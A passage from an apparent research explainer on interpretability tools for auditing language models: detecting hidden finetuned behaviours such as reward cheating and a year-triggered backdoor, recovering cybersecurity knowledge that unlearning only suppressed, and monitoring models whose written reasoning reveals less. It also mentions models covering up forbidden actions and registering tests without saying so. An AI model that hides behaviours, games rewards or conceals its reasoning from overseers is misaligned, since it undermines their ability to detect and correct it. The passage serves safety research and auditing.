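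Even a method that passes these controls may find only one of several good explanations. If a network has several mechanisms that can each produce a behaviour alone, any of them may pass an ablation test. This redundancy seems common in language models. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press about Shone and Dunlap's work, removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts.

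One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another major Latin American writer. A researcher with labels for the altered neurons might have predicted that the model would stop naming García Márquez. To predict Borges, the researcher would also have needed to know which clues remained and how the model would weigh them.

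### Finding hidden behaviours

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help an auditor discover what a model has been trained to do. According to 新智元, they used 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Ten were harmless controls, and 58 gave the model a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts, cheating to earn rewards, or making assumptions about the user's gender. Some made the model hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and deny correct guesses.

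Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor, without knowing what each model had been trained to do. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set:

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better than the one without them on 31 and worse on one. But steering raised the score by 21 percentage points over outputs alone, and neuron readings added another 14, so the readings account for less than half of the total improvement.

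One audit comes close to the kind of prediction testingthewaters wants. Finetuning had taught a model to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

The neurons were useful because finetuning seems to reuse neurons whose functions were set in earlier training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the ones that had changed to identify the new behaviour. This method requires access to the original model, and would be harder to apply to behaviour that developed gradually during main training, because there might be no earlier version that was clearly free of it.

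The percentages cover only models trained to have a hidden behavior, so they do not measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each model had been trained to do, which nobody would have in a real investigation.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack into computers. They usually check the result with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options.

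Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. They found this by changing the question, without using interpretability. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) had earlier recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge, also without examining the models' internals. They retrained unlearned models on some of the missing facts, and accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from them returned to 88% of its original level.

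Examining the neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden. With one group of methods, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the model's calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test worked this way. Another group let the model work out the answer, then suppressed it just before the output. Neurons already active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method, TAR.

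Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the model's activations raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

These interventions support the prediction that an unlearned model could give dangerous answers again after a small change to its weights. A researcher could make this useful prediction without a full account of how the model stores facts about hacking.

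### Neurons or trained tools?

Shone and Dunlap's neurons matched trained methods at steering but usually lost to trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Their main advantage as detectors is that they need no labelled examples, so researchers could use them to detect a new kind of misbehaviour before collecting examples of it.

Goodfire's own monitoring work relies on trained tools. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), published less than two months before its main study of neurons, describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward. The two publications are compatible, since a probe can combine evidence from a whole layer of neurons.

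Another alternative turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The team checked these findings with other methods. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with this tool than with the alternatives. But training rewards the descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true.

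Two leading laboratories have moved towards this kind of practical work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

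Part of the reason is that newer models reveal less of their thinking in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also has to investigate past misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its outputs may not reveal.
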